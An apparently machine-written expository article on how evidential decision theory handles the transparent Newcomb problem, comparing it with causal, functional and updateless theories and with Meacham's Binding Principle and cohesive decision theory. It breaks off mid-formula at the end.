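# Evidential decision theory on the transparent Newcomb problem

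## The problem, and why evidential decision theory takes both boxes

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a person ought to choose when the outcome is uncertain. The physicist William Newcomb invented it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. A person faces two boxes. The small box visibly holds $1,000. The big box is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person can take only the big box, which philosophers call one-boxing, or take both, which they call two-boxing. Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record studied the person. It put the million in the big box if it predicted one-boxing, and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The contents can no longer change when the person chooses.

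The transparent Newcomb problem, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper described early on and Gary Drescher later revised, differs from the original only in that the big box is transparent too. The person therefore sees whether the million is there before choosing. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends two-boxing in both versions, but evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends one-boxing when the big box is opaque and two-boxing when it is transparent.

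Philosophers have never agreed on even the opaque version. Everitt, Leike and Hutter, in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), cite a 2009 survey in which 31.4% of philosophers favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing. Neal, in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), notes that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus.

### Two ways to compute expected utility

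EDT and CDT both recommend the act with the highest expected utility. An act's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. (Money can stand in for utility here, because the usual statement of the problem assumes that the person cares only about money and values each extra dollar equally.) The two theories differ in which probabilities they use.

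Evidential decision theory is the rule to choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it, given all one's evidence. In the notation of Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, lightly simplified, the follower of EDT picks the act that maximises

E(V | observation, act)

where V is the value of the outcome. Decision theorists often gloss this as "news value". Imagine learning, from a source you trust completely, that you are about to perform a certain act. How good would that news be? EDT recommends the act that would make the best news.

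Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The formula is E(V | observation, do(act)), where "do" means setting the act from outside, letting its effects follow, and leaving everything else as it was. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) compares the two theories using a population. EDT ranks acts by how the people who choose them fare, while CDT ranks acts by how people would fare if everybody were made to choose them. The two rankings usually agree, but they differ in Newcomb's problem because one-boxing is correlated with a full box without causing the box to be full.

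Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice a person makes. With the big box opaque there is nothing relevant to observe, and EDT's sums are these:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So EDT recommends one-boxing by a huge margin. It would do so even with a much less accurate predictor, because with these prizes one-boxing has the higher expected payoff at any accuracy above 50.05%. Everitt and colleagues likewise observe that a predictor barely better than chance is enough if the stakes are high enough.

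A follower of CDT instead uses the same probability p that the big box is full for both options, because the choice can't affect p. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so two-boxing is better for every value of p.

Wolfgang Schwarz, in the lecture notes *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, presents another argument for two-boxing. Imagine a friend who helped fill the boxes and can signal which choice would pay more. If the big box is empty, the friend will signal two-boxing, since $1,000 beats nothing. If it is full, the friend will still signal two-boxing, since $1,001,000 beats $1,000,000. The chooser knows the advice before getting it and so, the argument goes, has no reason not to follow it. When the big box is opaque, a follower of EDT can reply that the friend knows something the chooser doesn't, and that one-boxing is much the better bet given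 what the chooser knows. That reply isn't available in the transparent problem, because the chooser can see everything the friend can see.

### With both boxes in view

If the person sees the million in the big box, they get $1,000,000 conditional on one-boxing and $1,001,000 conditional on two-boxing. If they see that the big box is empty, they get $0 conditional on one-boxing and $1,000 conditional on two-boxing.

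| What the person sees | EDT's value for one-boxing | EDT's value for two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Full big box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Empty big box | $0 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing wins by $1,000 in each row, and the sums for CDT are identical. The 99% has vanished from the arithmetic.

The formula is the same one that recommended one-boxing in the opaque case, except that it now also conditions on what the person sees in the big box. In the opaque case, one-boxing made it very likely that the big box was full. Once the person can see the contents, the act is no longer evidence about them. Learning "I am about to one-box" would only tell the person that they are about to give up $1,000.

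*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) traces how a person's act is evidence about what is in the box. The act is evidence of what sort of chooser they are, which is evidence of what the predictor predicted, and the prediction determines the contents. Seeing the contents reveals the prediction, so the act gives no further evidence about it. The act is then linked to the money only through its direct effect on the payoff, and two-boxing always pays $1,000 more.

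One of Neal's conditions for the standard, opaque problem is that nothing the person knows while deliberating may change the probability, given either act, that the predictor was right. If the predictor is 99% accurate, that probability must be 99% given one-boxing and 99% given two-boxing. Seeing inside the box violates this condition. After seeing the million, the person knows that the predictor was right if they one-box and wrong if they two-box. Their act is still evidence about whether the predictor made a mistake, but that evidence is worth nothing to them because they aren't paid for the predictor's mistakes or successes.

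A version where looking is optional shows that looking itself leads evidential agents to take both boxes. Everitt and colleagues gave simulated agents the chance to peek into the opaque box before choosing. Their evidential agents declined because they would have two-boxed after peeking, and then they one-boxed. The causal agent was indifferent to peeking because it would take both boxes either way.

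### What the verdict takes for granted

EDT calculates an act's expected utility using the probability of each outcome given the act, which is the probability of the two together divided by the probability of the act. If the person is certain not to perform the act, this means dividing by zero, so the act has no expected utility. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. An agent that already knows which bill it will take cannot compute the expected utility of taking the other. Yudkowsky and Soares leave such acts out of the comparison.

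This matters for the transparent problem because taking both boxes in front of a full box would have probability zero if the person thought the predictor could not be wrong. On seeing the million, the person would then have only one act left to evaluate. Careful statements of the problem therefore have the chooser believe there is some chance, however small, that the predictor is wrong. In Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, for instance, the predictor has been right in a couple of dozen games but not in a thousand, or else is right 99% of the time.

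Two-boxing would also be ruled out if the person were already certain of one-boxing. Such a person one-boxes, the predictor foresees this, and the big box is full. But EDT has not recommended one-boxing here, because the person never compared the two acts. Yudkowsky and Soares note this exception to their own calculation and credit Wolfgang Spohn with the general point that extreme enough starting beliefs can make a follower of EDT do anything. Certainty of two-boxing doesn't change the result, since it leaves only two-boxing to consider, which EDT would have recommended anyway.

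If an act has a small positive probability, evidential decision theory can calculate its expected value, but the result may not be sensible. The value of an improbable act depends on what the person thinks would explain it. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), an agent is almost certain to take a poor option and would take the best one only if cosmic rays struck its circuits. Conditional on taking the best option, the agent concludes that it is damaged, so it may rank the poor option higher.

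Something similar could upset the transparent problem. Suppose you see a full box and imagine learning that you will take both. Either the predictor has made a mistake or you are misperceiving the box. Arbital stipulates that the predictor has made a mistake, which matters because two-boxing would be bad news again if it suggested that the million was an illusion. With these prizes, EDT still recommends two-boxing so long as learning that you will two-box raises the probability of an illusion by less than one in a thousand. That seems a safe assumption for an ordinary person looking at an ordinary box, with a predictor known to err one time in a hundred. It would be much less safe if the predictor's errors were rarer than hallucinations.

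### Two rules for filling the box

The predictor fills the big box if it predicts one-boxing, but a person might choose differently depending on whether they see that box full or empty. We haven't yet specified which of these choices the predictor tries to predict.

A policy assigns an act to each possible observation. Here there are two possible observations and two acts, so there are four policies. A follower of EDT doesn't choose among them directly, but chooses an act after seeing the boxes. The resulting policy is to two-box whether they see a full box or an empty one.

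The fill rule is the exact condition that the predicted behaviour must meet for the predictor to fill the big box. Authors use two fill rules, often without noting the difference.

- **Rule (a):** fill the big box if the person would one-box on seeing it full. This is the rule in Yudkowsky and Soares. What the person would do in front of an empty box is irrelevant.
- **Rule (b):** fill the big box if the person's actual choice will be one-boxing. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, uses this one.

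Rule (b) sounds closer to the original problem, but it has a difficulty that the opaque version doesn't. The prediction determines what the person sees, and what the person sees can determine the choice. Suppose a contrary person two-boxes on seeing a full box and one-boxes on seeing an empty one. No prediction of this person's choice can come true, because the predictor fills the box if it predicts one-boxing and leaves it empty if it predicts two-boxing. MacDermott and colleagues solve this by making the prediction depend on the person's policy instead of the act. Rule (a) does this by using one part of the policy, the response to a full box. Meacham keeps rule (b) and bars contrary people from playing.

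The reverse policy is to one-box if the big box is full and two-box if it is empty. Either prediction would then come true, so the predictor can in effect decide what the person does. Meacham stipulates that the predictor is stingy in this case and leaves the big box empty.

With those provisos in place, and a predictor that in fact never errs, the winnings are as follows. (The people choosing still have to think an error possible, for the reason given above.)

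| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Winnings under rule (a) | Winnings under rule (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One-box | Two-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Two-box | One-box | $0 | Barred from playing |
| Two-box | Two-box (EDT's policy) | $1,000 | $1,000 |

EDT's policy earns $1,000 under either rule. To earn the million under rule (a), a person need only be willing to leave the $1,000 behind when they can see the million, whatever they would do if the big box were empty. Under rule (b), they must be willing to one-box whatever they see. This is a stranger policy, since it means leaving the $1,000 behind even when the big box is visibly empty, and going home with nothing. Someone with this policy never has to do that if the predictor is perfect, but has to one time in a hundred if the predictor errs that often.

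This extra demand comes entirely from the stingy predictor. Suppose the predictor were generous and filled the box whenever either prediction would come true. The person who one-boxes on full and two-boxes on empty would then get the million under rule (b) as well, and the two rules would pay the same to everyone allowed to play. A generous predictor would not help a follower of EDT, who takes both boxes whether the box is full or empty, so a prediction of one-boxing would be false either way.

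## The argument that evidentialists end up poor

In the opaque problem, followers of EDT usually get a million dollars and followers of CDT usually get a thousand. Evidentialists have long taunted causalists with the question "Why ain'cha rich?", arguing that a decision theory is faulty if its followers predictably end up poorer than others. In the transparent problem, the same argument counts against EDT, because its followers usually get $1,000 while people willing to leave the small box behind get the million.

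Yudkowsky and Soares credit the transparent problem to Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real*, but Gibbard and Harper published a version in 1978, in one of the papers that founded CDT. Greene (2018) quotes their wording in *Success-First Decision Theories*. In their version, the subject takes whatever is in the opaque box, learns what it is, and then decides whether to take the thousand as well. The box starts out opaque, but the subject knows its contents before making the only remaining choice.

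The transparent case helps to defend CDT because under EDT, as under CDT, the subject should take the thousand. Anyone who thinks that poverty refutes CDT in the opaque case therefore has to explain why it doesn't refute EDT in this one. Gallow (2019), in *Riches and Rationality*, credits this move to Gibbard and Harper and to Frank Arntzenius, and retells it as a conversation between two game-show contestants. Erica, who one-boxed and won a million, taunts Chloe, who two-boxed. Chloe reminds her of an earlier round with two transparent cups. The right cup always held $10, and the left cup held $100 only if the predictor expected the contestant to leave the $10 behind. Both women had found the left cup empty. Another contestant, Fred, found the $100 and took it, but left the $10. Erica agrees that Fred should have taken the $10 too. But Fred won more than she did in that round, which by her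 own standard should count as evidence that he was right. Erica answers that she and Fred faced different choices.

Chloe's argument doesn't require that Fred chose well, and she plainly doesn't think he did. Greene notes that Arntzenius called people who one-box in the transparent problem "insane". Used this way, the case only deprives evidentialists of the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument. People who keep that argument and give up EDT can instead use the case to argue for one-boxing. Arbital does this, presenting the problem as a correction to the widespread view that EDT is the theory for people who accept the argument.

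### Lewis on rewarding irrationality

Gibbard and Harper concluded that in the opaque problem, a good enough predictor can make irrational people richer by rewarding those it expects to be irrational. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), David Lewis asked whether evidentialists must accept this too. As a two-boxer, he hoped the answer was yes, but he concluded that it was no.

Lewis imagines that the predictor changes sides. It used to leave the million for people who it expected to do what CDT counts as irrational. Now it announces that it will leave the million only for people who it expects to do what EDT counts as irrational, whichever act that is. (If neither act is irrational, it never leaves the million.) Let p₁ be the chooser's probability that the million is there given one-boxing, and p₂ the same probability given two-boxing. The small box is worth a thousandth of the million, so EDT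 favours one-boxing exactly when p₁ is greater than p₂ + 0.001. There are three possibilities:

- **p₁ is less than p₂ + 0.001.** One-boxing is irrational, so the predictor rewards it. But then p₁ is close to 1 and p₂ is close to 0, which makes p₁ the larger.
- **p₁ equals p₂ + 0.001.** Neither act is irrational, so there is never a million. But then p₁ and p₂ are both about 0, and the two acts don't tie after all.
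- **p₁ is greater than p₂ + 0.001.** Two-boxing is irrational, so the predictor rewards it. But then p₁ is close to 0 and p₂ is close to 1.

All three are contradictory, so the predictor can't carry out the new plan. Convincing people that an act will bring them a million is enough to make that act rational according to EDT. Lewis concluded that nobody can richly reward evidential irrationality in advance "unless by surprise". Some of his colleagues objected that the proof would not apply to a chooser who was already certain of two-boxing, because p₁ would be undefined. Lewis replied that a person who is certain what they will do is no longer deliberating.

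Lewis doesn't discuss visible boxes, and his proof doesn't carry over to them. The proof assumes a chooser who is nearly convinced that the predictor got their act right, whichever act they consider. Someone looking at a full box can't be convinced of this, because the predictor was wrong if they two-box. The probability that the box is full is 1 for them whichever act they consider, and 0 for someone looking at an empty box. One-boxing is evidentially irrational in both cases, and the predictor can reward it without contradiction.

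The reward isn't a surprise either. An evidentialist who hears the rules in advance and knows how she reasons should be 99% confident that she'll find the big box empty. Lewis's point still holds when she chooses, because by then she expects the big box to hold the same amount whichever act she picks. Her loss is predictable only before she looks. So the transparent problem is an objection to EDT only if it is fair to judge her choice from her position before she looked.

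### Drescher's argument for leaving the thousand

Gary Drescher thinks a person should leave the thousand behind even when the million is in plain view. In the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher (2009) summarized his book's reasoning, starting with what it means to choose in a deterministic world.

A computer program that simulates a world with agents in it determines everything that will happen there. An agent with fruit on one side and a cliff on the other should still work out what would happen if it moved each way, and then move towards the fruit. Drescher holds that choosing is this kind of computation, so the agent really chooses, just as a calculator really adds, even though the outcome was inevitable.

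On this view, an agent should choose by considering what would be the case if they acted in a certain way. Drescher argues that this "would be-if" relation can connect an act to things that the act doesn't cause. Suppose the universe is deterministic, and say that a past state of the universe has property P if the laws of physics imply that Drescher's right hand is up exactly a billion years later. If he wants the universe to have had property P a billion years ago, he need only raise his hand now. Raising it doesn't change the past or cause anything in it. But if he kept his hand down because the past is fixed, he would needlessly pass up something he wanted. Drescher concludes that he has as much choice about that past state as about his hand.

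Newcomb's predictor in effect offers money for a particular past state of the world. It takes a detailed snapshot of the world shortly before the choice and simulates what the person will do. In Drescher's transparent version, the simulated person sees a million in the big box, and the predictor fills the real box only if the simulated person leaves the thousand. Drescher argues that if you see the million, you should take only the big box, because if you were to take both, the snapshot would have been different and the big box would be empty. He grants that this is shockingly counterintuitive, since the money is there and can't disappear. But he points out that people who accept his reasoning get the million, while people who don't accept it never see it.

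The hand-raising example supports this last step less well than it supports one-boxing in the opaque problem. Nobody in the example has looked up the state of the universe a billion years ago. If Drescher had a reliable record showing that the past state lacked property P, raising his hand to make it otherwise would be much less natural. He would then be closer to the position of someone who can see that the box is full.

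Drescher says that his book's view could pass for "a modified evidentialist theory". Like EDT, it allows people to act for the sake of things they don't cause, but it differs from EDT in what it holds fixed. A follower of EDT who has seen the million takes it to be there whatever they do, whereas Drescher's chooser supposes that even the visible contents would have been different if they had chosen differently.

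Drescher has not said exactly what the relation is, though. A 2009 review of *Good and Real* on the blog Bayesian Investor describes it as something between a cause and a correlation. The reviewer agrees that one-boxing is right, but can't see why the relation should count for more than a correlation unless it is causation. Drescher conceded much of this in 2009, when he told an audience that a fully convincing case would need a theory of "would be-if", which he hadn't presented, and that the formal accounts by Lewis and by the computer scientist Judea Pearl were not necessarily the right ones for making choices. He hoped that Yudkowsky and others would find something more rigorous.

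### Parfit's hitchhiker and three arguments

Yudkowsky and Soares offer functional decision theory (FDT) as such a theory. Under FDT, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. Before calculating anything, they try to make one-boxing in the transparent problem seem less strange by comparing it with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit.

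A hitchhiker is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city only if she'll pay $1,000 from a cash machine when they get there. The driver can't enforce the deal, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the hitchhiker as losing $1,000,000. Once she is in the city, paying gains her nothing, so CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money. If she knows she will follow that recommendation, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves her to die.

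Yudkowsky and Soares hold that paying the driver is exactly equivalent to leaving the $1,000 in front of a full box. Adding $1,001,000 to each of the hitchhiker's outcomes makes the payoffs match. Paying in the city then comes to $1,000,000, the same as one-boxing on a full box. Refusing to pay comes to $1,001,000, the same as two-boxing on a full box, and dying in the desert comes to $1,000, the same as two-boxing on an empty one. Yet many people think the hitchhiker should pay and the person with the boxes should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the framing is responsible, and conclude that such intuitions deserve little trust. They also mention that cheating the driver means betraying someone who saved your life, but this matters more than they allow. If paying seems right because of gratitude or the duty to keep a promise, the intuition is no evidence about what someone who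 cares only about money should do.

They go on to give three arguments for one-boxing.

Followers of CDT and EDT would both bind themselves to one-box on seeing a full box if they had the chance before the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that, with a 99% accurate predictor, this would raise their expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,010. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind yourself, it is also rational to act predictably as though you had. Binding takes foresight and may require giving something up, while an FDT agent gets the same result without either. They add that using a correct theory should be rational by that theory's own standards, but by CDT's standards its followers should stop using it for future problems of this kind. Some causalists, including James Joyce, accept that consequence and see nothing irrational in it. They hold that you can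 have good reason to remove an option in advance without having reason to refuse it if it is still available.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether the big box is full. This conflicts with the view, common among economists, that a rational person should never expect to be worse off for learning something.

The value of the blindfold depends on how the predictor treats it. If the predictor foresees the blindfold and predicts the choice the person will make while wearing it, the blindfold restores the opaque problem and raises an evidentialist's expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000. But under the fill rule that Yudkowsky and Soares state, the predictor considers what the person would do on seeing a full box. An evidentialist who knows that she would take both boxes in that case also knows that the box is probably empty, whatever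 she does blindfolded. Taking only that box would give her no further evidence that it is full, so she takes both, and the blindfold is worth nothing to her. The argument therefore works only if the predictor adjusts to the blindfold, or if the chooser is unsure how she would react to seeing the million and treats her blindfolded choice as evidence of that reaction.

The argument from utility is that FDT agents almost always see a full box, while EDT and CDT agents almost always see an empty one, so FDT agents get more of what they want. Yudkowsky and Soares say that this argument gives the other two arguments their force. They suggest it would be odd to hide decision theory textbooks from a daughter you love in case she adopted the correct theory and did worse.

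This is the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument again, and the traditional answer is that the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some problems are rigged. A predictor could reward everyone who picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet, and that would be no reason to choose alphabetically. But they reply that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what people will do, not to how they decide, and that anyone can take just one box.

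Greene traces the dispute to a disagreement about what an experiment should vary. If we vary the act and hold fixed everything it doesn't cause, two-boxers always come out $1,000 ahead, whether the boxes are opaque or transparent. If we vary the decision theory people follow and let the predictor study each group, the groups that one-box get rich. Greene favours testing theories rather than acts. Schwarz agrees that FDT agents do better on average in the transparent problem, but thinks it is a fallacy to infer that they choose better.

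### FDT's calculation in front of a full box

An FDT agent who sees the million doesn't rule out the cases in which the box is empty. She considers what would follow from each output her decision procedure could give on seeing a full box. The prediction depends on that output, so it varies too. If the predictor errs, she may find the box empty. Yudkowsky and Soares show that she would then two-box, since under their fill rule she gains nothing by leaving the thousand.

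| Output on seeing a full box | Predictor right (99%) | Predictor wrong (1%) | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | Box full, she gets $1,000,000 | Box empty, she gets $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Two-box | Box empty, she gets $1,000 | Box full, she gets $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

She takes only the big box. Her uncertainty about what she would do if it were empty hardly matters. If she were certain to leave the thousand in that case too, the totals would be $990,000 for taking only the big box when it is full and $10,010 for taking both.

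The lower row is the peculiar one. The agent sees a million dollars, but when she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines a situation where the million probably isn't there. She believes what she sees, but reasons that if this procedure recommended two-boxing, she would probably be looking at an empty box instead.

The calculation requires an account of what would follow if a fixed procedure had a different output, and nobody has a satisfactory one. If the procedure recommends one-boxing on this input, it does so of logical necessity. Asking what would happen if it recommended two-boxing is like asking what would happen if 6,288 + 1,048 were not 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. Their formula requires as input a graph showing what depends on the procedure's output, and they don't know how to work out such a graph from observation and experiment.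 They think the difficulty is technical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures that may turn out to be contradictions. But those mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true, while an FDT agent may be almost certain that her procedure one-boxes and must still imagine that it doesn't. Drescher's "would be-if" relation also lacks a satisfactory account of such cases.

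### Whether the difference lies in updating or in causation

Timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's earlier theory, also recommends one-boxing, because the box would have been empty if the person's algorithm had recommended taking both. Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a family of theories that rank policies using prior probabilities. Arbital explains that UDT recommends one-boxing because the policy with the highest expected utility before anyone looks includes one-boxing when the box is full.

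FDT differs from EDT in using prior probabilities and in its unusual notion of dependence, and either difference might explain why its followers get rich. MacDermott and colleagues separate the two with mechanised causal graphs, which are causal diagrams with an extra node for the rule behind each variable. One node is the person's decision D, and another is the decision rule that produces it, which here amounts to the person's policy. The prediction depends on the decision rule. A theory "updates" if it evaluates D given what the person has observed, and is updateless if it evaluates the decision rule without conditioning on the observation. Each kind can be evidential, causal or functional, which makes six theories.

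The table below also includes the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents with identical source code each decide whether to cooperate. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

| Theory | Opaque Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two-box | Two-box | Defect |
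| FDT with updating | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One-box | One-box | Defect |
| FDT | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |

In the transparent column, the three theories that update take both boxes and the three updateless ones take only one. FDT's notion of dependence makes no difference there, since even an updateless causalist one-boxes. The predictor studied the person, so the person's decision rule is an ordinary physical cause of the prediction. FDT's notion matters in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where updateless CDT defects and FDT cooperates.

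Switching from acts to policies isn't enough by itself. If the person evaluates whole policies but still takes the full box as given, every policy includes the million, and two-boxing on a full box again comes out best. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that to act as you would have precommitted to act, you must both choose a policy and stop conditioning on what you see. Timeless decision theory is a partial exception, since it takes account of the full box but lets the contents change in the imagined alternative. The updating version of FDT in the table keeps the contents fixed.

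Updateless EDT is still an evidential theory, but it maximises E(V | policy) instead of E(V | observation, act). With a 99% accurate predictor, it gives the same expected values as FDT, $990,010 and $11,000. It needs only ordinary conditional probabilities, not an account of what would follow if a fixed procedure had a different output. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because the two seem to disagree only on problems that philosophers already suspect are badly defined. An evidentialist who wants the million can therefore still judge options by the outcomes they are evidence for, provided that she judges policies as if she hadn't yet looked in the box.

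## Meacham on binding and cohesive decision theory

Meacham arrived at nearly the same theory in 2010 by a different route. He started from the fact that an evidentialist could get the million if she could bind herself, meaning irrevocably commit in advance to a course of action. He asked whether that fact is an adequate defense of EDT when she can't bind herself and ends up poor.

Many people who favour one-boxing seem to be thinking about commitment. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz reports that few of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class he taught used EDT's reasoning. Instead, they argued that committing to one-boxing would make it likely that the million is there. After some discussion, many of them agreed that the same argument supports one-boxing when both boxes are transparent.

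### The Binding Principle

The idea that binding might excuse a decision theory comes from a puzzle called Satan's Apple. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) use it to test ordinary decision theory in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that the offers end within a finite time. She stays in the Garden of Eden unless she takes infinitely many pieces, in which case she is expelled. In Meacham's version, the whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility to her and expulsion lowers her utility by 10.

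Suppose Eve is sure that her decision about one piece won't influence her decisions about the others. She is then better off taking that piece whatever she does about the rest, so she takes it. She reasons the same way about every piece, takes them all, and ends up nine units worse off than if she had refused them all. Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal decision theorists, accept that each of her choices is rational. If she could bind herself to taking the first million pieces and no more, she would do very well. In their view, rational people in situations like this are punished "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

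Meacham generalises this as the Binding Principle: if a decision theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, that result does not count against the theory. Arntzenius and his co-authors confirmed to him that this was their position. The principle must be restricted to theories that use only a person's current credences (degrees of belief), utilities and available acts. Otherwise it would excuse the rule that people should maximise expected utility if they can bind themselves and minimise it if they can't.

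Binding could mean an extra option or extra willpower. If it is an option, a person can pick any policy at each point in a series of decisions and go straight to the outcome that following it would have produced. If it is willpower, she has no additional options, but she always carries out her plans. Meacham points out that willpower can't help someone who always follows EDT. If she resolves to one-box and then sees the million, EDT recommends taking both boxes, so she can't keep her resolution and still follow EDT. With binding as an option, she follows EDT in making a single choice before she looks, and she has nothing left to decide afterwards. The Binding Principle therefore concerns binding as an option.

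### What the principle would do for evidentialists

Suppose that before an evidentialist sees the boxes, she can either bind herself to one-box whatever she sees or leave the choice to her later self, who will take both boxes. Binding herself has far higher expected utility under Meacham's fill rule, as it did under Yudkowsky and Soares's, so she binds herself and usually gets the million. She does this even if the predictor has already acted, because as long as she hasn't seen the boxes, binding herself is evidence that the million is there.

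A causalist would pay for binding only if it could influence the prediction. Meacham therefore considers an opaque Newcomb problem in which the predictor acted before the chooser was born. Nothing a causalist does in her lifetime can affect what is in the opaque box, so she takes both boxes and gets $1,000 even if she can bind herself. The Binding Principle would excuse EDT's failure in the transparent problem but not CDT's failure in the opaque one. Gibbard and Harper's use of the transparent case against the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument would then fail, as would Arntzenius's later attempt to make the same point with bets on baseball. Evidentialists could again use the argument against causalists, which is awkward for the three causalists who proposed the principle.

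In a footnote, Meacham considers the retort that if making the prediction before birth defeats the causalist, giving the agent the information before birth may likewise defeat the evidentialist. Suppose the evidentialist's initial credences, the ones she starts life with, already include the contents of both boxes. She then has no period of ignorance in which binding herself would be good news. She takes both boxes and ends up poor, whether or not she can bind herself.

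Meacham answers that the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument has no force here. The argument counts against a theory when its followers can expect in advance that one act will generally make people richer, but choose the other. This evidentialist never expects that. If the big box is empty, she has always believed, correctly, that one-boxing would get her nothing and two-boxing would get her $1,000. A critic might instead appeal to objective chances, stipulating that the predictor has a 99.9% chance of success, so that one-boxers have the higher expected gain whatever she believes. Meacham replies that if she doesn't know the chances, the critic is exploiting her ignorance. If she does know them, her initial credences don't match them, and people whose credences conflict with known chances can expect to do badly by those chances.

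This answer also raises a problem for critics of EDT. A woman born knowing that the big box is empty and a woman who learned it a minute ago now have the same relevant evidence and face the same payoffs. If EDT's advice to take both boxes is no objection to the theory in the first case, critics have to explain why it is an objection in the second, where the woman didn't know until a minute ago.

### Whether EDT recommends itself

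The transparent problem also raises a doubt about EDT that doesn't depend on comparing its followers with anyone else. In 1982 the philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out that choosing a decision theory is itself a decision, so one can apply a decision theory to it. Meacham calls a theory self-recommending, from a given person's point of view, if it ranks the policies that describe its followers among the highest.

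Meacham doesn't expect a theory to recommend itself to everyone. Someone who knows that a coin landed heads, and knows she will forget this before she can bet on it, should prefer the policy of always betting on heads to the policy of following EDT. The problem in that case is her memory. Meacham also sets aside people who expect their values to change or who expect to lapse from the theory. But someone about to face the transparent problem may have none of these problems, and EDT still fails to recommend itself to her. Before she looks, EDT ranks the policy of one-boxing whatever she sees far above the policy of following EDT.

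The blindfold that Yudkowsky and Soares describe results from this conflict. Isaacs and Levinstein's *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024) describes a similar case, called Optional Newcomb, in which an evidentialist pays $1 to keep the contents of the opaque box hidden from her, and the predictor reliably foresees both the payment and her later choice. She would rather keep the dollar and commit her later self to one-boxing, but she can't. Isaacs and Levinstein don't consider this especially damaging to EDT, because paying the dollar prevents a later choice that she now regards as a mistake.

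If the agent can bind herself, the conflict disappears, because EDT recommends that she bind herself to the policy it ranks highest. Under the Binding Principle, this failure would therefore not count against EDT either.

### Why Meacham rejects the principle

Meacham compares the principle with an earlier defence of CDT. In a case called Death in Damascus, a man must spend tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo. Death, a very reliable predictor, has predicted which city he will choose and will be waiting there. Whichever city the man settles on, he has reason to think he would live longer in the other, so under CDT he can't be satisfied with either choice. Some causalists replied that this problem arises only for people who can't perform a "mixed act", such as letting a coin decide.

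Meacham thinks this replaces the original case with a different one. A case with mixed acts has more options, and it also assumes that Death can't predict the coin. The man's chance of surviving rises from almost zero to 50%. Having such a coin is desirable, but so is being omniscient, and nobody thinks we can ignore a theory's bad results for people who aren't omniscient.

He makes the same objection to the Binding Principle. A problem that includes binding acts is a different problem, and success there doesn't cancel failure in the original. Greene agrees, because the available acts are part of what defines a decision problem. In the transparent case, for example, an evidentialist who binds herself before looking chooses in the same ignorance as someone facing the opaque problem, and it was already clear that EDT recommends one-boxing to people who haven't looked.

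The principle may seem plausible because it resembles a weaker claim based on "ought implies can". If no decision rule could avoid a bad result without binding, a theory isn't at fault for failing to avoid it. Meacham accepts this claim but points out that it doesn't help EDT, because people who follow a rule of one-boxing whatever they see tend to get the million without binding themselves.

Schwarz has more sympathy for binding. He has argued that ideally rational agents need a capacity to randomise, and he is somewhat inclined to say the same about a capacity to bind oneself. On that view, an evidentialist who can't bind herself falls short of ideal rationality, so what happens to her needn't count entirely against EDT. Arntzenius and colleagues, by contrast, deny in their 2003 draft that lacking this capacity is a deficiency in rationality. In any case, people who lack it still need to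 know which boxes to take.

Without the Binding Principle, the transparent case counts against EDT, and the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument no longer favours EDT over CDT. Meacham calls the result a demerit, to be weighed with a theory's other merits and demerits, and allows that some standard theory may still be the most plausible overall.

### Cohesive decision theory

To show that a rule can avoid these results without binding, Meacham constructs one. Cohesive decision theory tells a person to do what she would have bound herself to do, had she been able to. It ranks each comprehensive strategy S, a policy covering every decision problem, by its cohesive expected utility:

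CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w)

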